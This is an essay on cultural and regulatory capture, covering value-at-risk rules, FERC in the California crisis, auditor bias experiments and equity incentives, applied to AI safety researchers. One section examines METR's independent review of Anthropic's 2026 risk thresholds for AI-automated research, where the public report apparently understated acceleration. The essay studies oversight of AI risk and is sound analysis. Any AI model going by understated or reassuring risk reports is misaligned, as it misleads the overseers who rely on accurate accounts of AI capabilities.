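Value-at-risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, leaving aside the worst few outcomes. A bank with a one-day 99% value-at-risk of $10 million expects to lose no more than that on 99 days out of 100. If L is the loss, the 99% value-at-risk is the smallest number v for which

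P(L ≤ v) ≥ 0.99

One common way to estimate it is to apply each past change in market prices to the bank's current holdings and find the loss that only 1% of the results exceed.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, added the measure to its capital rules in 1996. Banks with approved models could use them to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. The models had to estimate losses over ten days at the 99% level, using at least a year of price data. A bank generally had to hold at least three times its average estimate over the previous 60 trading days, so an average of $40 million meant at least $120 million of capital.

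Value-at-risk leaves out how bad the worst outcomes are. A trading strategy might earn $1 million on 995 days out of 1,000 and lose $500 million on the other five. Its one-day 99% value-at-risk would show no loss, because the large losses all fall within the 1% of days that the measure ignores. Yet the strategy would lose about $1.5 million a day on average. The rules let banks turn a one-day figure into a ten-day one by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which would still leave out the large losses.

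Supervisors did test the models, by counting the days on which a bank lost more than its model had predicted. A bank with four or fewer such days in a year of about 250 trading days faced no penalty. The imaginary strategy's losses would exceed the predicted figure about once a year, so it would nearly always pass. The test took no account of how much the bank lost on those days.

Adair Turner's 2009 review for Britain's Financial Services Authority identified other gaps. Models based on a short, calm period of history produced low estimates of risk. They also assumed that each bank's trades had no effect on the market, although banks with similar models may all try to sell at once.

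Supervisors had good reasons to accept value-at-risk anyway. In 1993 the Basel Committee had proposed its own standard set of charges. Banks objected that these gave too little credit for offsetting holdings and no incentive for banks to improve their own models. Both objections had merit. Supervisors also lacked the staff to build a separate model of every large bank, and value-at-risk gave them a single figure they could compare with actual losses. The multiplier of three suggests that they had limited trust in that figure.

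This can happen to a supervisor who neither admires bankers nor feels like one of them. The harm was that once the number was in the rules, a supervisor could spend a career checking whether a bank had calculated it correctly, without asking whether it was the right thing to calculate. In 2016, after twenty years and a financial crisis, the Basel Committee agreed to replace it with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. For the imaginary strategy, that would be about $99 million.

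### Four colleagues and one test

Shared measurements also affect how much a group's agreement is worth. Suppose a safety researcher starts with even odds on a claim, for example that a new model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. Four colleagues each report evidence that favours the claim 3 to 1, meaning that the evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the researcher can multiply them:

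1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

The odds are now 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. But if all four colleagues relied on the same internal test, the researcher should count that test only once. The odds would then be 3 to 1, or 75%, and the chance that the claim is false would be 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 82. If two colleagues relied on one test and two on another, the odds would be 9 to 1, or 90%.

Each colleague in this example can honestly report being 75% sure, but the listener makes a mistake by counting colleagues instead of tests. This mistake is easy to make inside a company, where people have usually discussed the results before anyone asks for their opinions, and just as easy for a journalist or an official who interviews all four.

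A test is worse still if it would give the same result whether or not the claim is true. Its result supports both possibilities equally, so the odds stay even no matter how many people cite it. American energy regulators relied on something close to such a test when California's electricity prices rose in 2000.

### What the regulators missed in California

Three private utilities had long produced, transmitted and sold most of California's electricity. When the state opened its wholesale markets in 1998, the utilities sold most of their power stations and had to buy electricity from producers such as Duke and traders such as Enron. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had to keep prices "just and reasonable", which it now took to mean the prices that a competitive market would produce, so its main task was to prevent market power, the ability of a seller to raise prices without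 losing business.

From April 2000 onward, dozens of sellers repeatedly had that power. Economists later attributed at least 59% of that summer's price increases to it. The crisis bankrupted utilities and nearly brought down the electricity system, but until early 2001 FERC blamed genuine shortages and resisted California's pleas to intervene.

Rilinger (2023), in *Who captures whom?*, used three archives and 36 interviews to find out why, and concluded that the commissioners had sincerely misunderstood what was happening. There was reason to suspect material capture, since Enron had recommended three of the people who chaired FERC around that time and another worked for Enron as a registered lobbyist. But congressional and other investigations found no evidence that the company had bought decisions. FERC also imposed price caps that Enron and other sellers opposed, and the crisis damaged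 the commissioners' own careers.

He distinguished two kinds of misunderstanding. In an information problem, regulators would recognise the misconduct if they saw the evidence, but they don't receive or notice it. In a worldview problem, they receive the evidence but draw the wrong conclusion because their basic picture of the market is wrong.

There were some signs that FERC lacked information. It did not collect the transaction data that would have revealed market power. In 2001, when it required sellers to justify prices above a certain level, they sent it thousands of pages of printouts a day, which its staff did not review. But California's market monitors had been sending FERC clear evidence for years. In August and October 1998 they submitted two reports, with graphs and the underlying data, that blamed sudden price rises on market power. One monitor remembered travelling to Washington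 at least twice to persuade the commissioners. FERC considered the reports and replied that the accused companies "meet the Commission's generation market power standard".

The problem with that standard was that it ignored demand. FERC's test measured how concentrated a market was, using an index that adds up the squares of the sellers' market shares and multiplies the total by 10,000. A hypothetical market with ten equal sellers scores 1,000, which suggests healthy competition, no matter how much power customers need. Suppose each seller can supply 100 megawatts. When customers need 850 megawatts, the other nine sellers can cover demand if one holds out for a higher price. When customers need 950 megawatts, the other nine can supply only 900, so every seller is indispensable and can charge almost anything.

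Electricity makes this problem severe because the grid operator has to match supply and demand at every moment, and customers at the time could not see prices change and cut back in response. Congested lines can also isolate part of the grid within minutes, leaving only a few sellers there. Some of FERC's own economists understood this, and two of them pointed out in a 1999 article that bottlenecks could give even small producers local market power. But only about ten people in their office worked on electricity, and the commissioners, mostly lawyers, paid them little attention.

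### An error that hurt the people who caused it

Rilinger traced the commissioners' picture of the market to a legal doctrine called the contract path, which assumed that electricity travels along a direct route from seller to buyer. In fact, power spreads over the whole grid. The utilities invented the idea in the 1960s for their internal accounts. In the 1980s they lobbied FERC to adopt it because it let them charge themselves less than independent producers for using the utilities' lines. FERC knew the doctrine was a fiction, but it was simple and familiar and kept disputes manageable.

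By the late 1990s, a generation of lawyers had learned from the doctrine to think about electricity sales without thinking about the grid. They saw a market as a certain number of buyers and sellers, so counting the sellers seemed a sensible way to check for market power. Enron and the other sellers benefited from this misunderstanding and encouraged it during the crisis, but the utilities, which became the main victims, had created it years before.

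A firm can therefore create an information problem within weeks, by hiding documents or sending too many, while a worldview usually takes years to become part of laws, training and routines. By then, the people who promoted it may have different interests or may have left. The companies that gained from FERC's inaction, for example, were not the ones responsible for it.

Rilinger's evidence is stronger on what FERC misunderstood than on why. The monitors' reports and FERC's replies survive in its files, so there is little doubt that the commissioners had the information. The link from the contract path to the faulty test is more of an interpretation. FERC adapted the test from federal merger guidelines, which the utilities had not written, and lawyers used to ordinary merger cases might have made the same mistake without the doctrine. This is also only one case, but it shows that who benefits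 from an error is unreliable evidence of who caused it.

The case fits Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture poorly. The utilities deliberately influenced FERC, but they wanted an advantage over competitors in the 1980s, not a regulator that would fail to notice market power in 2000.

### Frames that come from outside the industry

Sometimes the regulated industry did not supply the frame. In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz studied transcripts of the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates to explain why its members were so slow to see the 2008 crisis coming. They found that members tended to read uncomfortable facts in a positive light and treat anomalies as normal.

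Fligstein and his co-authors blamed the committee's main framework, macroeconomic theory, which describes an economy through totals such as output, employment and inflation. That framework made it hard for members to connect foreclosures with the securities that banks had built from mortgages, and to see the danger they posed to the whole economy. Members had access to each fact, so this was a worldview problem in Rilinger's sense.

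Committee members' training in macroeconomics could explain the Fed's mistake without capture. The field developed mainly in universities and central banks, and members would have learned it even without any contact with bankers. To count their blind spot as capture, one would need evidence that the financial industry had promoted this way of thinking or worked to keep it in place. As California shows, it is not enough that the blind spot suited the banks.

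Both explanations could still be true of the same institution. The rate-setting committee did not supervise banks day to day, so its transcripts are weak evidence of whether supervisors had absorbed the bankers' views. Buiter's complaint was also different, since he accused the Fed of reacting too strongly to Wall Street's distress once the crisis had begun. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because keeping officials away from bankers would not correct a blind spot they acquired in graduate school.

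Industry was much more active in the case Wendy Li studied in *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023), an ethnographic study of how rules about digital trade got into international trade agreements. In political theory, the first face of power is winning an open dispute, the second is keeping an issue off the agenda, and the third is shaping what people want so that no dispute arises. Li found that lobbyists took ideas that trade officials already shared and extended them to new subjects. The officials then used the new framings in their own research and in law.

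Trade officials, for example, already agree that tariffs are barriers to trade and that removing them usually serves the public. A lobbyist might describe a law requiring companies to store personal data inside a country as another barrier. An official who accepts the comparison will tend to see the law as something to remove, and a privacy advocate who defends it will sound like a protectionist. The official still wants to serve the public interest but has a new idea of what it includes.

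In Li's account, capture looks like consensus, and this consensus suppresses other interests and policies. Such capture is hard to detect because officials who agree for good reasons also look like a consensus. Li provides evidence for her case by tracing how the frames moved from lobbyists to officials, and Rilinger did the same with documents. An account of shared ideas at AI companies would need similar evidence about where the ideas began.

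### Safety frameworks as a shared measure of danger

Safety frameworks serve AI safety insiders partly as value-at-risk served bank supervisors, by determining which test results count as a sign of danger. A written threshold is useful because without one, researchers would have to argue about every release from scratch, and colleagues under pressure to launch could change the standard each time.

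But a threshold also replaces the broad question of whether a model is dangerous with the narrow one of whether it has crossed the threshold. A researcher who has spent a month on the narrow question may come to treat a "no" as the answer to both. The company might never test for a danger that the framework leaves out, fund work on it, or discuss it when deciding on a release. This is an inference from finance and electricity, since none of the evidence above concerns AI researchers.

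The comparison with bank supervisors is imperfect because safety researchers often help write the framework. They may have brought its ideas from the wider research field rather than absorbed them from the company. If academics, rival companies and independent evaluators all use the same concepts, a blind spot would resemble the Fed's macroeconomics more than Li's trade rules. It could be just as harmful, and changing employers would do little to correct it.

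### How fast was Anthropic speeding up?

A dispute in 2026 gives a rare view of how a company applied one of these thresholds. Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, disagreed about how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic.

They had disagreed about a related subject before. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI taking over research and development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and too coarse a set of answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do the research alone.

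Anthropic revised its threshold for this danger before its next report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version, which sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

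In August, Anthropic published a new risk report covering events up to 15 July. The company reported that AI had significantly sped up its AI research but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it held that rating with less conviction than before, because models now scored so high on the best task-based tests that the tests were no longer informative.

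*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

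METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In effect, METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration.

On the same day, METR released a larger study based on internal data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double the pace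 of the period between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate depended a good deal on how METR did the analysis:

| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Figures that would not have surprised the team | around 1.3 or 3 |

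The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and called this judgment substantially uncertain.

Early that November, Anthropic told investors in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it filed an amendment stating that it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, since the documentation assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the amendment also took future models into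 account.

### Shared framing, disagreement or successful review

The argument that people inside the company share a framing starts with the difference between Anthropic's two versions of the August report. People who think in terms of a threshold at 2 may find 1.97 reassuring, although an outsider would see almost no difference between 1.97 and 2. The miscounted answer in the February survey probably leaned toward reassurance too. Both slips are consistent with a group that expects to be below the threshold.

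But the private version is also the best evidence against this reading. Somebody at Anthropic wrote that the company might already have passed a factor of two, so the staff had the information and concepts to recognise it. FERC's commissioners never wrote anything comparable about market power. The public wording became more confident only after that recognition. The cause could have been softening as the draft passed through many reviewers, commercial caution, or a reasonable decision to report the central estimate.

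Outsiders had also expected less acceleration than the insiders reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If Anthropic's culture had hidden the acceleration from its staff, outsiders should have suspected it sooner.

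A shared frame could also bias judgment in the opposite direction. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that this figure is compatible with models improving only twice as fast, because progress also needs computing power for experiments and new ideas get harder to find. She estimates that doubling the overall pace might require researchers to work about ten times faster. Still, people who build a tool and use it all day may overrate it, and a company about to sell shares has reasons to look fast as well as safe. Because a shared frame could account for errors in either direction, it doesn't explain much without independent evidence.

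Ordinary disagreement explains the numbers better. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so honest analysts could end up on either side of two. The measurements also covered different periods, with Anthropic's August figures ending in July and METR's running into October. The dispute was mainly about how to describe a number very close to two, and both organizations agreed on the most important short-term conclusion, that catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

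The remaining reading, which has much to support it, is that the process worked because Anthropic let outsiders in. Without METR, the public would not have learned how uncertain the private report was. The terms of access had also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from that report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the November work, METR saw extensive internal data and could disclose when Anthropic had removed something.

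It is less clear that METR changed Anthropic's mind. The company had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and it based its decision on future models. But it had the right to redact METR's findings, so it had presumably read them before publication, and they may have influenced both filings. An early warning threshold is also supposed to trigger before the danger arrives, and METR thought it plausible that this one should have triggered in July.

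METR, Anthropic, Cotra and Mowshowitz now say roughly the same thing, but much of their evidence comes from Anthropic's records, so their agreement should not count as several independent confirmations. METR's main figure comes from an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic compiles, applied to models that METR did not itself test. Anthropic then broadly agreed with METR, and Cotra and Mowshowitz both relied heavily on METR's report. METR did choose its own methods and drew on interviews and other data, so its judgment adds something, though less than a separate set of measurements would.

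METR also depends on the industry for access. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study but received free tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. On its website, METR lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also supplied access and tokens. METR's willingness to publish an unwelcome finding is evidence that it doesn't simply defer to these companies. But it could still share their concepts, and it judged Anthropic by a threshold that Anthropic had written. In Rilinger's terms, access to internal data can solve an information problem but does less to correct a worldview problem, such as a mistaken belief that progress on well-specified tasks is the right thing to watch.

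Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers move faster. In a 4 December letter to the chair of a British parliamentary committee, the company's head for the UK and Ireland declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with a different background might well have read it differently.

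## Beliefs that fit one's interests

FERC's commissioners gained nothing from misunderstanding California's electricity market. But a bank regulator who believed in free financial markets before 2008 could benefit from that belief, because it suited the banks that might later offer a much better-paid job. An AI safety researcher who owns shares in the company is in a similar position when judging whether the company does more good than harm. In such cases, cultural and material capture can work together without anyone making a deal.

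Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their conduct, links people's beliefs to their interests. The psychologist Leon Festinger developed the theory in 1957. Someone who profits from an arrangement they think is harmful can give up the profit, put up with the discomfort, or come to believe that the arrangement does good, which is often the easiest option.

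### Workers who stop worrying

George Akerlof and William Dickens built cognitive dissonance into an economic model in 1982. In the model, as FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) outlines it, workers take hazardous jobs because the wages are relatively high, and afterwards change their beliefs about the danger. The model assumes that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, and that a belief tends to last once formed.

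An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A worker's job carries a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost him $100,000, an expected loss of $1,000 a year. Acknowledging the danger makes him worry, and he would pay $300 a year to avoid that worry. He can also avoid it by deciding that the job is safe. In the second year, a device that removes the danger may go on sale for $400. He would buy it if he had acknowledged the danger, but would see no need for it if he had decided the job was safe.

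Let p be the chance that the device appears. Leaving out the first year's accident risk, which is the same for both, their expected costs over the two years are:

Realistic worker: 300 + 400p + 1,300(1 − p) = 1,600 − 900p

Reassured worker: 1,000

Reassurance is cheaper whenever p is below two-thirds, so even a worker who foresaw all this might choose it. But if the device appears, he will run a $1,000 risk to save $400. The model can therefore justify a law requiring safety equipment.

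Kwak applied the idea to regulators. A regulator who sees the job as protecting ordinary people, and who thinks banks harm them, will feel tension when siding with a bank. One who believes that free markets are good for ordinary people can side with the bank, and benefit from doing so, with a clear conscience. Group identity, status and relationships can lead a regulator to this belief, and self-interest is a reason to keep it. Kwak argued this from theory, without evidence that particular regulators had formed their beliefs this way.

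The factory worker at least has a reason to stay realistic, because he is the one who would get hurt. If an accident would injure strangers instead, believing the work was safe would spare him worry without putting him in danger. A regulator who misjudges a bank bears only a small part of the loss, and so does a safety researcher who misjudges a model, unless the disaster is large enough to reach everybody. Even then, a researcher's private opinion has little effect on their own chance of being harmed.

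Kwak points out that a regulator who favours an industry purely for gain would switch sides for a better offer, but one who has adopted the industry's ideas may respond neither to a better offer nor to argument. Beliefs of this kind might therefore persist even if the payment later ends.

### Two sides reading one case file

In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two co-authors tested how being on one side of a dispute affects people's reading of evidence. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes, describes the design. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a fair settlement would be. They then had 30 minutes to settle,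 with imaginary legal fees mounting every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and the others only after reading it and making their guesses. Everybody knew their side when they bargained, so both groups had the same reasons to bluff. Yet pairs who had known their sides from the start settled less often, which suggests that knowing their side had affected how they understood the evidence.

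*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their side first again settled less often, and the self-serving way they weighed the legal arguments statistically accounted for the whole reduction. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis, which weighs rival hypotheses against the new data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success. It supports the direction of the original result, but the original estimate of the effect's size is probably too high.

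The litigation experiments also tested remedies. In Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff's *Creating Convergence* (1997), 98 business students argued the same motorcycle case in pairs, for points toward their grade in a negotiation class. Before bargaining, half read that disputants often overlook weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list theirs.

| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
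|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The instructions also told students that judges' rulings tend to disappoint both sides, so some may have adjusted their guesses to what they thought the experimenters wanted. However, the same researchers had earlier told people about the bias without asking for a list, and it made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought that they themselves were immune. Listing was therefore probably the main cause of the effect. The size of its contribution is less certain, because with only 23 pairs the remaining gap could plausibly have been anything from zero to about $16,000. The 2019 replication repeated the earlier experiment, so it does not settle this.

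Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found both lawyers and law students prone to self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a client. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) also review a field study that found similar bias in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. In part of that study, researchers asked each side which other districts were comparable to its own. Autor points out in his notes that negotiators may have chosen their comparisons tactically, and that without random assignment, other differences between the sides could explain the answers.

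### Impartial valuations from people with a client

Litigants are supposed to take sides, but a safety researcher is more like an auditor, who has to be impartial about the organisation paying for the work. In the first study in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms read five cases chosen because accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had.

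Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The imagined client affected approvals even though the auditors had reason to be on guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

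The next experiment added real money and a private judgment. It put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly, then each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The experimenter asked them to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million.

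In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They knew their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the panel's.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped the client would reward them with further business. These differences had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing from their client's success and could earn more by being accurate, but their valuations were still biased toward the client.

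In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a fixed fee. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged papers, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. The two sides' agents again gave different private estimates, $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The bias was $1.4 million among agents who never met their clients and $3.5 million among the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

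On this evidence, being on somebody's side is enough to distort a sincere judgment, even with no financial stake and hardly any relationship. That supports the cultural part of Kwak's theory. The experiment is much weaker evidence that money doesn't matter, because each combination of side and pay scheme had only about nine agents, too few to rule out a sizeable effect, and a few dollars may not influence people as a large sum would. Agents also gave their private valuations after their public advice, and may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just told their clients. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but think working professionals would feel even more pressure to be consistent. If so, a safety researcher who has publicly defended a model's release may find it hard to reassess the model impartially later.

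*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals fail to notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Penalties are a poor remedy for it because the threat of punishment works best on people who know they are doing wrong. The penalty is also distant and unlikely, while the client's influence is immediate.

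### Shares, sales and exit terms at AI companies

The stakes for AI safety insiders are far larger than those in these experiments. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. By June 2026 the company had an expected valuation of $965 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Fortune (2026) described private-market competition for its shares as "rabid". *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some employees had already sold part of their holdings, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a listing could let more of them sell.

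Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It provides for existing shareholders to sell shares alongside the company but leaves the price and number of shares blank. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will choose a majority of the board, and the company intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested".

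Employees other than the co-founders will receive a special class of stock with votes on limited matters and no economic rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but if he is right, it has given some power over them to founders and employees who may have a very large one.

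OpenAI's staff hold equity too, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expects the company to go public in 2027. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's share price also depends on advertising and many other things, so a delayed model should affect their wealth less.

Contracts can also make it expensive to speak. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back such equity, and OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. That July an Anthropic co-founder wrote on LessWrong that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. The co-founder said the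 company had never tied these clauses to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

Such a clause directly affects what people say by giving them a material incentive to keep quiet. Dissonance theory predicts that somebody who has accepted money and agreed to say nothing will also be more comfortable believing that there was nothing important to say.

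### Pay that rises along with loyalty

Kwak could point to influence without money, such as Steve Waldman's afternoon of cookies at the US Treasury, but an AI company provides its researchers with salary, shares, prestigious colleagues and most of the people they see each day. A researcher who stays for four years will usually have earned more equity, made more friends and come to feel more like an insider. If that researcher now thinks better of the company than on the first day, the reason could be any of these changes or four years of seeing how the company handles danger.

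Moore and colleagues could separate the effects of pay from those of relationships because they assigned both at random. The closest equivalent in a company would be a difference in wealth that has little to do with the researchers themselves. For example, two people with similar jobs and views might have joined a year apart, with the earlier one receiving shares at a small fraction of the later price. If the richer one became more reassuring about the company's risks, money would be a plausible cause. The comparison would still be imperfect because the earlier recruit joined a smaller company and may have been more committed to it.

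### What a promise to donate changes

Some of this wealth is meant for charity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars.

Suppose a researcher owns shares worth $10 million and has pledged 80% of them to charity. If the company delays a model and the share price halves, the researcher personally loses $1 million, instead of the $5 million they would have lost without the pledge. But the charities lose the other $4 million, so a researcher who cares about their work on malaria or AI safety also has an unselfish reason to hope for a high share price.

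An unselfish interest may be even harder to notice. Unease about getting rich from a risky technology can serve as a warning sign to a researcher, and a pledge to donate the money can remove that unease even though the researcher still owns the shares. The stake in the share price disappears only when someone sells the shares, so a donor who has already given them to a fund that sold them is much freer of that interest than one who intends to give later. Even selling the shares would not remove the tendency to take sides that Moore and colleagues found in agents paid a fixed fee.

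An outside safety group that expected donations of Anthropic stock would also have a financial reason to want the company to do well, although nobody has shown that this affects what such groups conclude.

### Early recruits and people who turned the money down

One reply is that many safety researchers took these jobs before anyone could expect to get rich from them. Nobody who joined Anthropic in 2021 could have counted on a valuation close to a trillion dollars five years later. Money is therefore a poor explanation of why these people first thought a safety-minded company should build advanced AI. Selection is a better one, since people who already held that view were more likely to join.

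Akerlof and Dickens's model, however, mainly covers what happens after someone takes the job. The earliest recruits are likely to have the most valuable shares, and they have also spent years acting on their decision to join. An interest they acquired after forming their belief cannot have caused it, but it could make them slower to give the belief up when the evidence changes.

Some insiders have been willing to give up money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign the exit agreement, though he expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. His choice shows that a large financial stake need not determine what a person believes or says, but we can infer little from it about the colleagues who stayed. They may have considered the same risks and honestly reached a different conclusion, or they may have avoided thinking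 about the risks because that was easier.

A belief can serve someone's interests and still be true. Both sides in a lawsuit have an interest in the outcome, and one of them may well be right. The experiments give a reason to put less weight on an insider's assurance that the company is doing good, and to look harder at the evidence behind it, but they are not evidence that the company is doing harm.

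The same discount applies to critics. Someone who gave up a fortune by leaving a company would find it painful to conclude that the company was fairly safe after all, and dissonance theory predicts that they will become more certain of the danger. A researcher at a non-profit whose funding depends on public alarm about AI also has an interest, though usually a much smaller one than an employee with millions of dollars in shares.

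## Telling capture apart from honest belief

We cannot tell how someone came to hold a belief just from knowing that they have a stake in it. Suppose two safety researchers both conclude that a new model is safe to release. One studied the test results and would have reached the same conclusion if they had worked at a university. The other picked up the belief from admired colleagues over a year of shared lunches. Both will sincerely give the same reasons.

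The main objection to the theory of cultural capture is that capture is hard to tell apart from honest belief, so critics can apply the label to anybody who agrees with an industry. A captured official would deny the charge, but so would an official who had weighed the arguments and found the industry's better.

### Why Kwak kept a concept he could rarely prove

In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak recalled that the hard part of writing his chapter had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In the chapter, he explained why proof would usually be impossible. Material capture is already hard to identify because officials always cite some reason other than self-interest. Cultural capture is even harder to identify because the beliefs it encourages usually have plausible arguments behind them, and an official could always have been persuaded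 by those arguments instead. Experimenters can separate people's motives in a laboratory, but Kwak thought this was unlikely to be practical with real regulatory policy.

Kwak kept the concept partly because he thought it defied common sense to assume that officials form their beliefs by reason alone. He also had a practical reason, since rules against bribery leave officials open to every other influence. He accepted that existing rules might already be ideal, but he wanted people to reach that conclusion consciously and not by default.

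That is a good argument for general precautions, which do not require proof about individuals. Judges, for example, step aside from cases involving their relatives without anyone having to show that they would have been unfair. But the argument does not justify calling a particular official captured. Kwak seems to accept this. In an interview with ProMarket, he described how Congress exempted "qualified mortgages" from some requirements after the crisis, and how lobbying then helped to broaden the definition until it covered about 95% of mortgages. He said it was impossible to determine whether an individual case like this was cultural capture.

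### Emails from inside the SEC

In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) returned to the problem and "completely" conceded it. He wrote that regulatory decisions have too many possible causes, and that it is hard to find data on, for example, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. But he thought the evidence was plain in one case.

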